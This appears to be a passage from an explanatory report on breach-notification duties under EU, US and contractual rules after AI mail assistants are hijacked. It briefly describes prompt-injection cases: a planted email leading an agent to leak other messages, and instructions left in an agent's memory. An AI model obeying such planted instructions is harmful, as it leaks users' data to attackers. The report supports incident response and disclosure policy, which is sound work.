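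When Rijo (2026) described the Council's agreement in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, Parliament had no position and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should have a position in February. The current rules apply until the Council and Parliament agree on a final text.

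The extra day would probably matter little, because first reports are necessarily general and details follow later, as Hickman points out (quoted by White & Case, 2026). The higher threshold would matter more, because under the Council's text the employer might not have to tell the authority about the 310 messages unless some of them were sensitive.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Two leaked price lists would almost certainly not require an early warning. Because potential damage counts, though, a hospital might have to give one if a hijacked agent had control over its systems, even before the agent had changed anything.

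Every US state has a breach notification law, typically covering a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or financial account details. California's also covers an email address with a password that opens an online account. The names, email addresses and orders of the 12 customers would not normally qualify, but a password in one of the 310 messages might. California's law applies to unauthorised acquisition of the data, while New York's also covers unauthorised access. If a hijacked agent read a protected record without sending it anywhere, notification could therefore be more likely to be required in New York than in California.

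The rule from the SEC, the US securities regulator, applies only to companies that report to it. Its four-business-day deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and the company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so it can apply to a theft through a hosted assistant. Theft of the price lists would be immaterial to most listed companies, but theft of a whole customer database might be material.

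### Why the AI Act may not apply

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the duty to report under Article 73 of the AI Act depends on harm as the Act defines it, so hijacking an agent does not by itself trigger the duty. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

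By that standard, Article 73 does not cover flaws such as EchoLeak unless they lead to such harm. Nor does it cover an instruction that sits unused in an agent's memory, even if the attacker could activate it tomorrow. A large leak might count as a breach of fundamental rights, because EU law includes the protection of personal data among them. Even then, only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and most mail assistants are not high-risk.

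This leaves regulators without reports of many incidents they could learn from. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest borrowing from aviation, where EU law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and generally avoids punishing the person who reports. A similar system could collect reports of hijacked agents that did no serious harm.

### Duties in contracts

A contract can require notice even when no law does. Slack's (2022) developer terms required developers to email its security team promptly about breaches of their user agreement or privacy policy that might affect Slack's customers or users. Slack (2025) clarified that security incidents and "known" breaches trigger this duty.

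The duty appears in a passage of the 2022 terms about applications offered to other organisations, so if the assistant in the invented example connected to Slack, the duty would most likely fall on its vendor. The employer may have no equivalent obligation, though it can still write to Slack. Under the same terms, Slack can step in directly if it sees a credible risk of harm to its customers, which gives a developer another reason to contact Slack first.

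Slack also promises, in its *Security Practices*, to notify affected customers without undue delay if Slack or its agents disclose their data without authorisation. "Agents" here presumably means people and companies acting for Slack, so a customer shouldn't assume that the promise covers data leaked by an AI agent that the customer connected.

The employer should also check its customer contracts, since some set a deadline in hours for reporting an incident. When it next renews its agreement with the assistant's vendor, it could ask to be told within 24 hours of any unauthorised access to stored tokens, and to be given the identifiers it needs to search its own logs.

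### When a vendor knows of no exploitation

Suppose the assistant's vendor fixes a flaw in its mailbox connector that let a planted email leak other messages, and finds no sign that anyone used it. Most of the laws above would not require a notice, because they apply to incidents, not flaws. NIS2 comes closest, since companies it covers must, where applicable, tell customers what they can do about a significant threat that may affect them. People disagree about whether the vendor should tell every customer who had connected a mailbox.

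Those in favour of warning customers point out that the vendor can search only its own records. A customer's mail log might show a message that the vendor had no reason to find suspicious, but the customer won't look without a warning, and the log may expire first. A patch also leaves planted emails and altered memories in place. Vendors also have a commercial interest in keeping quiet. Microsoft did not tell customers about the gap in Copilot's audit log, so some of them may have relied on that log to rule out a leak.

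Opponents of such warnings worry about the work they create for customers. If nobody used the flaw, every hour that customers spend checking is wasted, and some will replace keys or call lawyers when they only needed to search a log. Administrators who receive many warnings may also stop reading them, and companies that depend on several developer platforms already get many. Three such platforms had disclosed breaches by 4 November 2026, according to *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026).

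Whether a vendor should notify customers of a flaw that may have been exploited depends largely on how long they need to check for misuse. Suppose the vendor has 10,000 connected customers, each needs an hour to investigate, and a person's time costs $100 an hour. The notice then costs customers $1 million in total. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker secretly used the flaw against 200 customers, and a warning would save each of them $50,000, the expected benefit is only $100,000, so the notice isn't worth sending. But if the vendor supplies a log search that takes three minutes, the cost falls to $50,000 and the notice is worthwhile.

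Customers ignoring notices is a smaller problem than it seems, because a customer who ignores one gets no benefit from it but also does almost no work. The real harm comes later, if that customer also ignores a notice about an actual theft. A vendor can reduce this risk by making notices about actual thefts look different from other notices. Palo Alto Networks, another Drift customer, did something similar when it contacted the limited number of its customers whose exposed data might be more sensitive.

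For a flaw with no known victims, the vendor could post a short advisory and show it to administrators when they sign in, as Cloudflare did with its dashboard banners after the Drift theft. The advisory would list the dates the flaw was open, the connectors affected and the log search to run. The vendor would send "action required" emails only to customers whose records show signs of an attack or whose credentials may have leaked.

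The advisory should also state which records the vendor checked and how far back they go. If the flaw was open for nine months and the vendor keeps logs for 30 days, it has no logs from the first eight. Customers then have a much better reason to spend the hour, especially if they connected a mailbox full of contracts or passwords.
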